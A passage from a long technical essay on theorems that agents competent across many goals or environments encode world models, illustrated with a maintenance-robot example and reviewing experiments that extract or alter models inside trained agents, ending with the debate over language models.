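Richens and colleagues compare this theorem with their own using an example in which one variable, X, causes another, Y, within a single time step. An agent can plan perfectly for any goal if it knows how likely each combination of X and Y is after each action. Those probabilities are almost always compatible with either direction of causation, so the agent doesn't need to know whether X causes Y or Y causes X.

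Suppose the robot in either workshop can run the machine for an hour and then see the temperature and the fuse together. The result is "hot and blown" or "cool and intact" with probability 0.4 each, and the other two combinations have probability 0.1 each. The transition function is therefore the same in both workshops, and one policy can be optimal for every goal in both. Then someone installs a cooler that keeps the machine cool. The fuse now blows 20% of the time in the heat-first workshop, where the robot should call the engineer, and 50% of the time in the fuse-first workshop, where it should pack a fuse. A robot that knows only the transition function cannot tell which to do.

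The example depends on the robot being unable to change the temperature. If cooling the machine were one of its actions, the transition function would include the effect of cooling on the fuse. The example also depends on both changes happening between two observations. If the robot looked every second, and the state left nothing out, the transition function would show whether the machine heated up before or after the fuse blew. Adapting to shifts thus requires extra causal knowledge about changes that the agent cannot make itself and does not observe often enough to tell apart.

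| | New goals | New environments |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The environment's probabilities | The utility function |
| What the agent's actions do | Change the state | Leave the variables behind the utility unchanged |
| What gives the outsider a scale | Repeated trials | Mixtures with a known q |
| What the outsider recovers | Effects of the agent's actions | Causes upstream of the utility |

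Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Their example shows that adapting requires some extra knowledge, but "strictly more" also implies that an agent able to adapt must know everything a goal-pursuing agent knows. The causal theorem doesn't establish this, because it covers only decisions that don't change the environment. The robot's packing choices show how heat affects fuses, but not how often replacing a fuse gets the machine running. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to decisions that change the environment, but they do not prove it.

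They do prove a converse, that anyone with the causal model can compute the best decision under any shift, for any utility that depends on the variables in the model. An agent's choices on one job in many environments can therefore be enough to work out the best decisions on other jobs, provided that the new jobs depend only on variables upstream of the old one. In the fuse-first workshop, the temperature is downstream of the fuse, so the packing decisions would not show whether to bring a fan.

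The theorem also implies that the robot can't work out which workshop it is in from records of ordinary days, however many it has. No training method can therefore prepare it for every shift using those records alone, unless the method makes further assumptions. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the problem of adapting. Data from changed conditions can help even if they are incomplete. For example, if someone deliberately blew fuses for a month, temperature readings alone could distinguish the workshops, because the machine would be hot on 80% of days in the fuse-first workshop but still on only 50% of days in the heat-first one.

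### Effects of actions and what might have happened

A model recovered from competence at goals has some causal content, because it predicts what the agent's own actions bring about. Nayebi makes this explicit for agents that do well only on average. The recovered transition probabilities approximate the effects of intervening on the action, with the same average error as before, provided that an action has the same effect whether the agent chooses it or an outsider imposes it. Any difference between the two effects adds to the error. Suppose a dispatcher sends the robot to the radio only when the office is staffed, and the robot's description of the state leaves out staffing. The robot's record of answered calls would then overstate how often the office answers at a random hour.

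The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question: which variables are associated, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened if someone had acted differently in a past case. Nayebi shows that a perfect transition function doesn't generally answer questions of the third kind, called counterfactuals.

The coin toss in Nayebi's proof can be recast as a robot calling an engineer on either of two radio channels, each of which gets an answer half the time. In one office, both channels ring on the same desk, and the engineer is there half the time. In another, the engineer always listens to exactly one channel, chosen at random each time. If the robot calls on channel A and gets an answer, channel B would also have worked in the first office but not in the second. Yet a call on either channel has the same odds of an answer in both offices,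 so the same policy is optimal in both for every goal about future calls.

If each action in each state has only one possible result, the transition function determines exactly what a different action would have done. Otherwise, finding out whether the robot's choice of channel was to blame for a missed call requires knowing how chance affects the two channels together. The causal theorem has the same limit, since it recovers the effects of interventions but not counterfactuals.

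### When nobody announces the change

The outsider's questions work only because the robot knows the mixture. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”*, an essay that explains the proof, objects that real agents learn about changes through senses that are themselves part of the world. The robot sees neither the temperature nor the fuse, yet its decision changes with q, as if it could sense q from outside the world.

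Richens and Everitt anticipate the objection in a footnote, and a commenter who calls the paper "our paper" repeats their answer below the essay. Adapting to a change is harder without being told about it, and an agent that can do so could also adapt when told, by ignoring the announcement. The theorem therefore covers that agent too.

The answer is valid, but it may cover very few agents. A robot that observes nothing and isn't told about the shift has to behave the same way under every shift. At best, it can guarantee a loss of at most 0.21 by packing the fuse 70% of the time, and it can work out that policy from the values of the fuse and the engineer alone. No such robot can keep its loss within δ if δ is below 0.21, and if δ is 0.21 or above, it can do so without a causal model. A thermometer wouldn't solve the problem, because a hot machine may have a new fuse. An agent can't adapt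 to an unannounced shift in something it can't detect, however much it knows about causes.

The assumption is more natural where people do announce changes. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot experiment on the patients, and has to work out how the treatment changes which diseases are likely and what the symptoms mean. The announcement doesn't include that information. Similarly, a robot told that "a colleague heated the machine" learns nothing about fuses unless it already knows what heat does.

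Some agents fall between these cases because they get clues and have to remember them. Nayebi considers an evaluation that switches between hidden regimes, such as weeks when a heater is on and weeks when it is off. Like the robot that had to remember whether it had replaced the fuse, an agent with a low average failure rate must usually keep track of the regime if regimes that look the same call for clearly opposite bets. Nayebi compares the function of such a persistent internal variable to that of an emotion, without making a claim about feeling.

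This is a much weaker requirement than a causal model. A robot that faced only two regimes could remember which one it was in and keep a separate list of responses for each, without any information about why the responses differ. Richens and Everitt rule out such lists by requiring good decisions under every mixture of interventions. A robot that has encountered only a few kinds of change could do well on all of them and still fail when someone installs the cooler.

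## Experiments that recover models from trained agents

Richens and Everitt's simulation did not use a trained agent, but later experiments recovered transition functions from agents that had learned from experience. Richens and colleagues, and then Lu and colleagues, did this with agents that already contained an explicit model. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) recovered models from agents designed without one, but it used the agents' value estimates instead of their choices.

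### Recovering a planner's own estimates

Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results in any state. They trained ten agents at each of eleven amounts of experience, between 500 and 10,000 random steps. Each agent learned a model from its steps and used it to plan for whatever goal it received, so the agents were model-based, as Richens and colleagues state in an appendix.

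The experiment used the simpler extraction method, in which an agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. Each agent chose by comparing the chances of the two runs under its own estimate of P, and the extraction algorithm received only the choices. The experiment therefore tests whether the algorithm can recover an agent's estimate from its choices, but not whether an agent trained without a model would have an estimate to recover.

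The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Depth of the questions | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Asking about deeper goals reduces the error at first, but beyond a depth of about 50 the error hardly changes. The remaining error is probably the agent's own. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times. If an action has five equally likely results, frequencies from 100 tries are off by about 0.03 on average, which is close to the error at depth 600. Under Cifuentes's theorem, the error from these goals keeps shrinking with depth if the agent is nearly optimal on all of them, but none of these agents was.

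Richens and colleagues report that the error fell roughly as one over the square root of depth. They define depth as the greatest goal depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed at or below 0.04, so it describes the agent rather than the questions put to it. The trend has the same shape as the theorem's error bound but does not directly test it, because agents with more experience could handle longer goals and also had better estimates.

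Every agent failed completely on some goals, at every depth tested, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The recovered models still had low errors, and the maintenance robot shows how that can happen. Suppose the office answers 30% of calls and the robot believes 33%. Offered a hundred unanswered calls in a row or 36 answered calls in a row, it chooses the answered calls, and its chance of success is about a two-thousandth of the best available. Its switching point still gives an estimate of about 0.33 for the answer rate, close to the true 0.30. A robot might also rely on a corridor that doesn't exist and never reach the radio. It would then fail every goal about calls, but its first turn would still reveal what it believed about the office.

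Nayebi's theorem on average failure offers some reassurance here, but it concerns the wagers on at most r answers, not these runs.

In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, whose agents also planned from counts, the average error on uncertified transitions stayed high and flat as the questions got deeper, as one would expect if the counts were wrong.

### Working backwards from values

Many model-free agents learn Q-values. Q(s,a,g) estimates the discounted reward that the agent will collect towards goal g if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. A goal here is any rule that gives each state a reward, such as 1 for being at the engineer's door and 0 elsewhere. Correct Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation

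Q(s,a,g) = Σ P(s'|s,a) [r(s',g) + γV(s',g)],

where r is the reward and γ the discount factor, as before, and V is the value of continuing from s'. Someone who has the agent's Q-values, policy and reward functions knows everything in this equation except the probabilities, and each further goal supplies another equation for the same probabilities.

The fuse repair with three possible results was a small example, since its values for two jobs fixed all three probabilities.

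Letcher and colleagues, who include Richens, recover a transition function from an agent's Q-values using a method they call P-learning. It keeps the Q-values fixed and adjusts a candidate transition function until the Bellman equation holds, whereas ordinary Q-learning keeps the environment fixed and adjusts the Q-values. With too few goals, many transition functions fit equally well. In a finite world, the basic version of P-learning then returns the one closest to its starting guess, so the result depends partly on that guess.

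### How many goals the values need

| Environment | Goals that guarantee a unique model |
|---|---|
| Finite, each action has one fixed result | 1 |
| Finite, random results | As many as there are states |
| Finite, at most N possible results per action | N − 1 if the outsider knows which results are possible, otherwise 2N − 1 |
| Continuous, fixed results | Finitely many if the reward rises smoothly towards a target; targets covering the whole space if the agent earns it only near the target |

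The entries for finite worlds hold for almost every choice of rewards. For continuous worlds with random outcomes, Letcher and colleagues' proof covers only agents that follow the same policy whatever the goal.

In a deterministic environment, one goal is enough because Q(s,a) must equal r + γV(s′), where s′ is the only possible next state. An observer can identify s′ by finding the state whose value satisfies this equation. This fails if two states have the same value, as two maze cells do when they are equally far from the only target, but a little random noise in the rewards breaks such ties. The Q-values must also be accurate enough to tell the states apart.

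Values carry much more information than the choices that Harwood and colleagues studied, but when actions have random results, the values for one goal do not always determine how the world works. For any number of states from four upwards, Letcher and colleagues construct different worlds that, for a fixed reward, have the same Q-values for every policy at every discount factor.

### What the trained agents encoded

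The experiments used agents trained with PQN, a form of Q-learning with neural networks, and with hindsight experience replay, which treats an attempt at one goal as practice for whatever the agent reached instead. There were ten training runs in each case. To test a recovered model, Letcher and colleagues computed policies for new goals using only that model, then measured how well those policies performed in the real environment.

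| Environment | Training goals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FourRooms, a grid of 68 cells, predictable moves | 1 | Exact model, best possible policies on two new goals |
| FourRooms with wind, which turns half of all moves sideways | 4 | Within about 1% of the best return on two new goals |
| FourRooms with four cells that teleport the agent at random | 20 | Within about 0.1% of the best return on two new goals |
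| MountainCar, a car that must build up speed to climb a hill | 4 | Normalised squared error of 0.0067 |
| Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints | 4 | Normalised squared error of 0.00012, near-best policies on three new goals |

The results with few goals partly reflect what the experimenters supplied. In the predictable grid they added noise to the rewards, and in the windy one they built into the procedure the fact that a move could end only in the same cell or one of its four neighbours. In the teleporting grid, 20 goals are far fewer than the 68 the theory requires, but only four cells have random outcomes.

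Reacher is the most surprising case. The arm's state consists of two angles and two angular velocities, and the agent had learned only to bring its fingertip near four points. The recovered model was good enough to plan how to reach a point twice as far from the centre, a given pair of joint angles, or a given pair of angular velocities. P-learning had fitted the model on a range that did not include those velocities. No training goal specified a velocity, but the value of a position goal depends on velocity because the arm's speed affects when the fingertip arrives.

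The Reacher agent's Q-values were poor, with a normalised error of 0.57. P-learning probably depends more on the values being consistent with one another than on their being accurate. Training moves each Q-value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the state that followed, so the values can reflect the dynamics before they are accurate.

The small normalised errors are weaker evidence than the planning results. In MountainCar, the car moves at most 4% of the track in one step. If the normalisation divides by the spread of states, a model that always predicts no movement would have an error of about 0.006, much the same as the recovered model's, but it would be useless for planning a route.

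Letcher and colleagues also trained a MountainCar agent on four velocity goals instead of four position goals. The two recovered models differed from each other by 0.00017, about 42 times less than they differed from the true dynamics. They take this as a sign that agents with different objectives can encode similar models. But the recovery method could also have caused the error that both models share, because it fitted the same kind of network each time, starting close to a prediction of no change.

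The starting guess can't fully explain the results, because better agents yielded better models. Across 42 network sizes in Reacher, the rank correlation between an agent's return and the error of its recovered model was −0.98, so an untrained or badly trained agent does not give a good model. A correlation of −1 would mean that a higher return always went with a lower error.

### Choices and values compared

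| | Extraction from choices | P-learning |
|---|---|---|
| What the outsider needs | The agent's first move on each bet | Q-values, policy and reward functions |
| Goals the agent must handle | Long runs of successes and failures, for every transition | Ordinary targets, from one up to the number of states |
| What the method returns | One transition probability at a time | A whole transition function |
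| Agents in the experiments | Planners with a learned model | Model-free agents |
| Scale | 20 states and 5 actions | 68 cells and 4 actions, or four continuous variables |

Extraction doesn't require access to an agent's internals, but the agent has to understand the bets. A FourRooms agent that has learned to walk to a given cell cannot accept a bet about ten successes in a row. An outsider would also have to ask about each of the grid's 18,496 transitions. Other researchers have trained agents to follow arbitrary instructions in linear temporal logic, the notation of the bets, and Richens and colleagues suggest trying extraction on those agents. That would test the theorem more directly than their own experiment did.

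P-learning uses the goals on which the agent trained, which makes it much more practical, but it requires access to the agent's Q-values, which not all agents have. It also infers the world model from those values rather than from the agent's success at its goals. If the values are consistent with a false model, P-learning will return that false model.

### Larger agents

Letcher and colleagues have not tested P-learning in very large finite environments, and their theory does not cover agents that see only part of the state. The closest experiment at a larger scale does not recover a model. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied a model-free agent after 10 billion steps in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns rewards for achievements such as collecting a diamond, which requires an iron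 pickaxe. The researchers changed one feature of a state at a time and checked whether the agent's value estimate changed as the game's rules imply.

| What the value estimate should show | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| A ripe plant is worth more than an unripe one | 99.3% |
| A diamond with an iron pickaxe is worth more than either alone or neither | 95.6% |
| Iron with a stone pickaxe is worth more than either alone or neither | 87.7% |
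| Nearby food matters most when health and food are both low | 83.2% |
| Nearby water matters most when health and water are both low | 82.3% |

The agent is unlikely to have passed the diamond test by adding separate bonuses for diamonds and pickaxes. Giving it a late-game inventory lowered its value estimate in 89% of test pairs, apparently because a full inventory means that few achievements remain. A pickaxe on its own therefore tends to lower the estimate, so the agent must have learned that the combination of a pickaxe and diamonds is different.

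The agent was far from competent at everything. It collected a diamond in only 35% of 10,000 test episodes, and it ended 69% of episodes by walking into lava, which carried no penalty. When Naderi and colleagues added a penalty for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava and collected diamonds more often.

These tests show that the value estimates reflect some of the game's rules, but they do not provide transition probabilities. P-learning probably could not recover them either, because the agent has a single reward function, sees only part of the map and moves among creatures it does not control.

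## Whether a model that can be extracted is contained in the agent or used by it

P-learning recovered usable models from agents whose designers had not given them any. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a world model. They do not conclude from extraction that the agents had been using those models, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

The paper's title has used both "need" and "contain", and "contain" is harder to interpret. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, takes "contain" to mean only that the policy determines the transition probabilities. He adds that the earlier causal theorem by Richens and Everitt leaves open whether the agent represents the recovered model internally. Cifuentes is more exact, writing that agents "contain enough information to compute a model".

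Saying that a world model can be extracted from an agent is the weakest of the four claims about what the agent has, and it can be true even if the agent never plans by using a model to simulate.

### A robot that looks up its answers

Suppose an engineer knows every probability in the maintenance robot's world. For each goal up to some depth, and each situation the robot could be in while pursuing it, the engineer works out the best action and writes it in a table. A situation is the present state and the progress made so far. A table with a row for each history would be infinite, because histories have no maximum length. The engineer installs the table and throws away the calculations. From then on, the robot looks up its goal and situation and performs the listed action.

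This robot is optimal, so the theorem applies to it with δ = 0. An outsider who offers it the wager on ten radio calls can infer the office's answering rate from its choices as accurately as from those of any other optimal agent. But nothing in the robot predicts the result of a call.

One could object that the engineer had the model. The information in the table had to come from somewhere, and a training process that filled in each row by trial and error would have needed a great deal of experience with the environment. This supports the title with "need", since nobody can produce such an agent without information about its world, but it doesn't settle what the finished robot contains.

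### What the size of the table rules out

A more common reply is that no such table could exist. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) consider the objection in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* because their account requires an agent to use a world model, a requirement they support by citing the theorems. They answer that a table would need an entry for every variation in circumstances and goals, which is infeasible in any complex setting. They conclude that a system that chooses well across many situations must contain something that predicts the outcome of each action, and must do its modelling "continuously on the fly".

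The first half of this reply is right. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ goals of depth three with at most two alternatives, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Its transition function has only 1,900 independent probabilities, which fit into about 2.4 kilobytes at ten bits each. The essay *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* gives the general reason, which is that even the most efficiently encoded table grows with its number of entries, while a program that computes the answers does not, so beyond some number of entries the program is shorter. An agent competent on all these goals must compute its choices from something far smaller than a list of those choices.

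The second half doesn't follow, partly because the extraction proof uses very few goals. With 49 trials per bet, the 20-state world needs about 98,000 questions, each with a one-bit answer, so a table of the robot's opening moves takes 12 kilobytes. The robot also needs a routine for reaching each state and counting results, but the same routine works for every bet. An agent competent on these bets alone could easily be a table, and its choices would still determine the whole transition function.

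That table can also be compressed. For any one transition, the 49 answers are a run of "more than" followed by a run of "at most", so the robot can store just the point where they change. This takes six bits per transition, or 1.5 kilobytes for the whole world. To place a bet, the robot compares r with the stored number. Dividing the stored number by 49 gives the outsider's estimate of the transition probability. Compression has turned a list of answers into something very close to a list of probabilities, much as Wentworth's information bottleneck forces a regulator to keep only the posterior. The robot now carries a model and acts on it, but it still simulates nothing, because it only compares two numbers and doesn't forecast what will happen.

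Ordinary goals combine many transitions, so an agent that handles them needs more than these thresholds, but it doesn't need to store probabilities. The agents that Letcher and colleagues trained stored Q-values in a network and took the action with the highest one, which requires no prediction of the next state. The experimenters, not the agents, recovered the dynamics from those values.

A commenter on *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* objected that there is no sharp line between lookup and computation, since a program might do a little arithmetic on its input and then look up the result. The reply granted that there is a spectrum of program lengths. Adlam and colleagues also concede that the difference is one of degree in ordinary, non-quantum systems. So the size argument shows that a general agent is some way from being a pure lookup table, but not that it is at the other end of the spectrum,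 where an agent works through the consequences of each action before choosing. Richens and colleagues say that deliberate planning is not necessary, or even desirable, in every situation.

Adlam and colleagues make a better argument from unfamiliar goals. An agent that relies on a table can only interpolate from neighbouring entries when it is given a goal that is not in the table, and this fails when features of the environment interact in unexpected ways. If the range of possible goals is large enough, a finite table and a program that computes the answers must therefore give different answers for some goals. Experimenters can test for this difference, provided that they use goals on which the agent has not practised.

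### How much of the work the outsider does

Li and colleagues require the function that reads off a model to be simple, and extraction does well by that standard. With a binary search, the outsider asks about six questions per transition and does one division. The sequence of questions depends only on the robot's answers, so the outsider doesn't supply the probability. A robot that always turned left would give an estimate of zero for every transition. Richens and colleagues call the method unsupervised for this reason. They contrast it with probes, which experimenters fit to labelled examples, so it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe or both together.

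P-learning does more of the work, since its result can depend partly on the starting guess, although better agents still yielded better models.

In both cases, the outsider also chooses the variables. Levine raises the question of whose variables a recovered model uses. The outsider sorts calls into "answered" and "unanswered", while the robot might sort them by who picks up. Levine mentions work by Wentworth and a co-author on conditions that guarantee the variables of two equally predictive models can be translated into one another. Without such a result, extraction shows that the robot's choices fit a model in the outsider's terms, but not whether the robot categorizes things the same way.

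A further doubt concerns goals that the agent is never given. In the theorem, a policy is a function over all goals up to some depth. A repair robot will encounter hardly any of these goals, so most of the function describes what the robot would do if given the others. One might hesitate to say that the robot has a model that exists only in these hypothetical responses.

We say that a pocket calculator can multiply two numbers that nobody has typed into it, because the circuit that would produce the answer is already there. A network's weights likewise fix its response to every wager, whether or not anyone offers it. The more serious problem is that the robot may answer the wagers arbitrarily if its training included nothing like them. The outsider would then extract nonsense, and the theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only agents that are competent on those goals.

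Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, explain why a robot might know only about its own routine. They distinguish a model that predicts what the agent would see after any sequence of actions from one that predicts only the interactions that actually occur. In their example, a hidden switch has two positions. One action resets it at random, the other leaves it alone, and a noisy sensor reports its position after each action. If the sensor is right 80% of the time, one reading after a reset justifies a confidence of 0.8, two readings that agree justify 0.94, three justify 0.985, and so on without end. A model that covers every possible sequence of actions therefore needs infinitely many states. But a controller that always resets the switch after leaving it alone once or twice never gets more than three readings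 between resets, so a handful of states is enough to predict its interactions.

A network trained only on its own behaviour might learn the small model. It would then predict its own future perfectly, but not what would happen if it left the switch alone for a week. Extraction from a competent agent recovers the larger model, because the goals used in extraction would take the agent outside its routine. Baltieri and colleagues recommend asking what a learned state is a state of before asking whether it is a belief about the world.

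### Looking for the model inside

Richens and colleagues argue that if a world model can be extracted from the policy of a sufficiently capable agent, the network's activations must encode that model. Their reason is that the policy is a function of the activations, which are the numbers the network computes on the way from input to output.

In one sense the robot must contain the model, because the information that makes it choose differently in different workshops has to be somewhere in the robot. But the theorem draws on its choices over many goals. While the robot considers a single bet, its activations need to determine only the choice on that bet, for instance by representing whether 3 is above or below the switching point. The rest of the model may exist only in the network's weights, as tendencies to respond differently to other goals. The activations may never contain the whole transition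 function, or even one probability, in a form that a simple function could read.

Transition probabilities are also hard to look for. Researchers usually train a probe, a simple function that predicts some feature of the environment from the activations. This works well for a state representation, because the state changes from moment to moment and the probe has to get it from the activations. But the office's answering rate never changes. A probe that outputs 0.3 whenever the robot is about to call may have learned that number in training and be using the activations only to recognise the situation.

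Li and colleagues count a model as learned only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the network's input. The finding fails this condition if the input identifies the robot's situation, because a probe on the input can then supply the 0.3 just as easily. Experimenters could avoid the problem by training one network across many workshops with different answering rates, then checking whether a probe recovers the rate in an unseen workshop.

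In 1981, the philosopher Gareth Evans asked what it is to know the rules of a language without being able to state them. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker might have learned the hundred meanings separately, and another might derive them from the twenty words. Both would interpret every sentence the same way. Evans argued that they differ in what causes their abilities. In the second speaker, a single inner state explains the understanding of all ten sentences that contain a given name, so the speaker should gain or lose those ten abilities together.

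The same test separates the robot with a table from a robot with an estimate. Suppose a new receptionist raises the office's answering rate from 0.3 to 0.5, and the robot practises only the wager on ten calls until it switches at 5. An outsider then offers it a choice between ten unanswered calls in a row and five answered calls in a row. The unanswered calls were the better bet at the old rate, but the new rate favours the answered calls. If the robot uses one stored estimate for both choices, practice on the first bet will correct the second. If it has separate entries for each, it will go on choosing the unanswered calls.

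*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) applies a related idea to foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. It gives a network new tasks and measures whether the network learns them as if it already held a particular model of the world. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) uses a simpler criterion, under which a record belongs to an agent's world model if the agent can use it to choose, check or revise later actions. This excludes even a perfectly legible model if later computation ignores the part of the network that holds it. It includes the robot's compressed list of switching points, and arguably each row of the table, which the robot uses for only one choice. Evans's test separates the list from the table better because it counts how many abilities depend on the same record.

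### Agreement with a model of one's own

A record that guides choices can be wrong, and the variant of the theorem that recovers an agent's subjective model allows for this. It requires only that the agent do nearly as well as possible according to that model.

A robot that acts on its beliefs will satisfy this variant's condition, but so will some robots that don't. The condition therefore does not test whether a robot uses a model. The engineer's table is consistent with the engineer's probabilities, true or false, although the robot holds none of them. In this respect the variant resembles the theory of Virgo and colleagues, in which an observer attributes beliefs to an agent based on its behaviour.

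The condition does exclude some agents. Suppose a robot switches at 5 in the wager on ten calls, and switches to ten unanswered calls when the alternative is three answered calls in a row. If the robot is optimal by its own model, the first choice implies an answering rate between about 0.45 and 0.55, and the second a rate between about 0.25 and 0.30. No single model makes both choices optimal, so the robot seems to have two separate habits and no general estimate of how often the office answers.

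When both answers are right, agreement between the two bets is weak evidence that they rely on a single estimate, because two separate accurate habits would also agree. A shared error is stronger evidence. If the robot overestimates the office to the same extent in unrelated bets, the errors probably have a common source. That source might still be an engineer who had the wrong number in mind while filling in the table, so somebody has to change the robot to find out whether the source is inside it.

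### Altering the plans of a Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues did this with a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. The agent was a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. It trained over 250 million moves without a built-in predictor of each move's effects, and ran its computation three times before each move.

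The researchers first guessed that the network might represent a plan by encoding, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each value was one of four directions or "never". They then trained linear probes to predict these values from the network's activity at the matching location, using 3,000 games for training and 1,000 others for testing. These probes did far better than probes given only the puzzle as input, which is the comparison that Li and colleagues' condition requires.

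Next they watched the predicted pushes form connected routes as the network computed. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles the agent seemed to start with an obvious route, find it blocked and replace it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it fifteen extra rounds of computation, the plans they read from it predicted its later actions more accurately.

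Finally, they tried to change its plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the pattern that the probe associated with "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the direction leading into the long route where that route began. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. The routes were for the agent itself in one kind of level and for a box in the other. The researchers made 200 levels of each kind by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size.

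| Layer altered | Agent's route, probe patterns | Agent's route, random patterns | Box's route, probe patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

There is strong evidence that the agent's own route depends on these patterns, but the evidence is weaker for the boxes, especially in the first layer. Random patterns succeeded surprisingly often, and their success rate varied between sets, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. Some disturbances apparently push the agent off the short route regardless of what they represent.

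The plans also appeared in training around the time the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent plans, in their sense of the word. They directly tested whether its plans influence its actions, but the evidence that it evaluates those plans is harder to quantify and comes mainly from examples where it seems to revise a bad one.

However, the probes decode a plan rather than a transition function. "A box will leave this square to the left" is a prediction about the agent and its environment together, which Baltieri and colleagues distinguish from a model of the environment under any action. A network that forms workable plans must have some information about the effects of pushes, but these probes don't locate it.

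Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, came closer with a different model-free Sokoban network, which they partly reverse-engineered. The network stores its future moves in particular channels of its hidden state, each for one direction of pushing. The connections between those channels encode how each action changes position, and the researchers describe them as part of a learned transition model. These connections extend a route forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over.

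Here part of a transition model can be identified inside the network, and the network computes with it. This part is simple because every push in Sokoban has a deterministic result, so the connections need to encode little more than "left means one square to the left". The theorem of Richens and colleagues does not explain why it is there, because Sokoban has irreversible moves, which the theorem excludes, and the agent has one kind of goal. The agent learned to plan during training, although no theorem requires an agent in this setting to have even an extractable model.

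It is unclear how common this is. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in an agent that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent with a different kind of network. But they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Their main network has one location for each square of the board, which may have made route-finding unusually easy to learn.

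### Whether tests of this kind are circular

Richens and colleagues are wary of treating such experiments as evidence that an agent has a world model. An experimenter who alters a representation expects the agent to adapt its behaviour as if the world had changed. In a footnote, they argue that this assumes the agent performs well under interventions. By an earlier theorem of Richens and Everitt, an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of interventions must have a causal model, so the experimenter would have assumed what the experiment was meant to establish.

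The worry is unjustified because experimenters measure the adaptation instead of taking it for granted. The Sokoban agent could have ignored the added patterns or become confused, as it often did with random ones. The patterns came from probes that the researchers had trained to predict behaviour in ordinary games, without any intervention. If they had instead searched for whatever patterns sent the agent down the long route, the intervention would have been guaranteed to succeed and would have shown very little.

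Passing the test also requires much less than the causal theorem assumes. If the maintenance robot starts fetching the engineer after an experimenter lowers its internal estimate for the fuse, it has responded sensibly to one change in one estimate. It can do this without encoding what blows fuses or what would happen if somebody cooled the machine. It would probably do badly under most of the shifts that Richens and Everitt consider.

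Still, the footnote identifies a limit. The experimenter must assume that the agent acts reasonably on whatever it represents in order to predict how its behaviour should change. When the prediction fails, as it did in at least 19% of the attempts to reroute a box, the experimenter cannot tell whether the pattern meant something else, the alteration was too weak, or the agent plans badly. Extraction has the same difficulty when the agent plans badly. Both methods need some assumption about competence, and the experimenter learns more from a success than from a failure.

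Extraction can show that the model implied by an agent's choices is accurate, and altering a representation can show that the agent uses it, but neither method alone can show both. An experimenter could combine them by extracting a probability, altering the pattern that seems to carry it, and extracting again. If a single estimate of the office's answering rate guides the robot, raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 should move the switch in the ten-call wager from 3 to 5. In the choice between ten unanswered calls and a run of answered ones, it should move the switch from three answered calls to about ten. In the robot with a table, changing one row would change only one answer.

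Neither group ran this experiment. The agents of Richens and colleagues planned with an explicit model, so altering the model would have changed their choices by design, and the Sokoban agent cannot take bets. The best candidates are probably the model-free agents that follow arbitrary instructions in linear temporal logic, because an experimenter could offer them the bets and examine their activations.

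## Whether the theorems apply to language models

Many people who cite the theorem have language models in mind rather than agents that follow temporal-logic instructions. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions, and many connect it to tools such as a web browser or a command line so that it can act as an agent. Researchers disagree about whether such a network has learned how the world works or only surface patterns in its text.

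### The dispute

In *No World Model, No General AI* (June 2025), Suwandi reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, claimed in March 2023 that a network good at predicting the next word has learned a compressed representation of the world. Suwandi argues that the theorem made this claim "not just a hypothesis, but a fundamental law governing all general agents".

Foundation models, including language models, can often do tasks they were not trained for, and some researchers explain this by saying that the networks have learned implicit world models. Richens and colleagues write that their theorem supports this explanation, because a network that has to do well on many varied training tasks must learn a model of its environment, which could then help it with new tasks. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen language models, goes further and cites the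 theorem as establishing world models "not merely as useful but as necessary" for general agents. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* quotes the view that "the LLM already has a very good world model".

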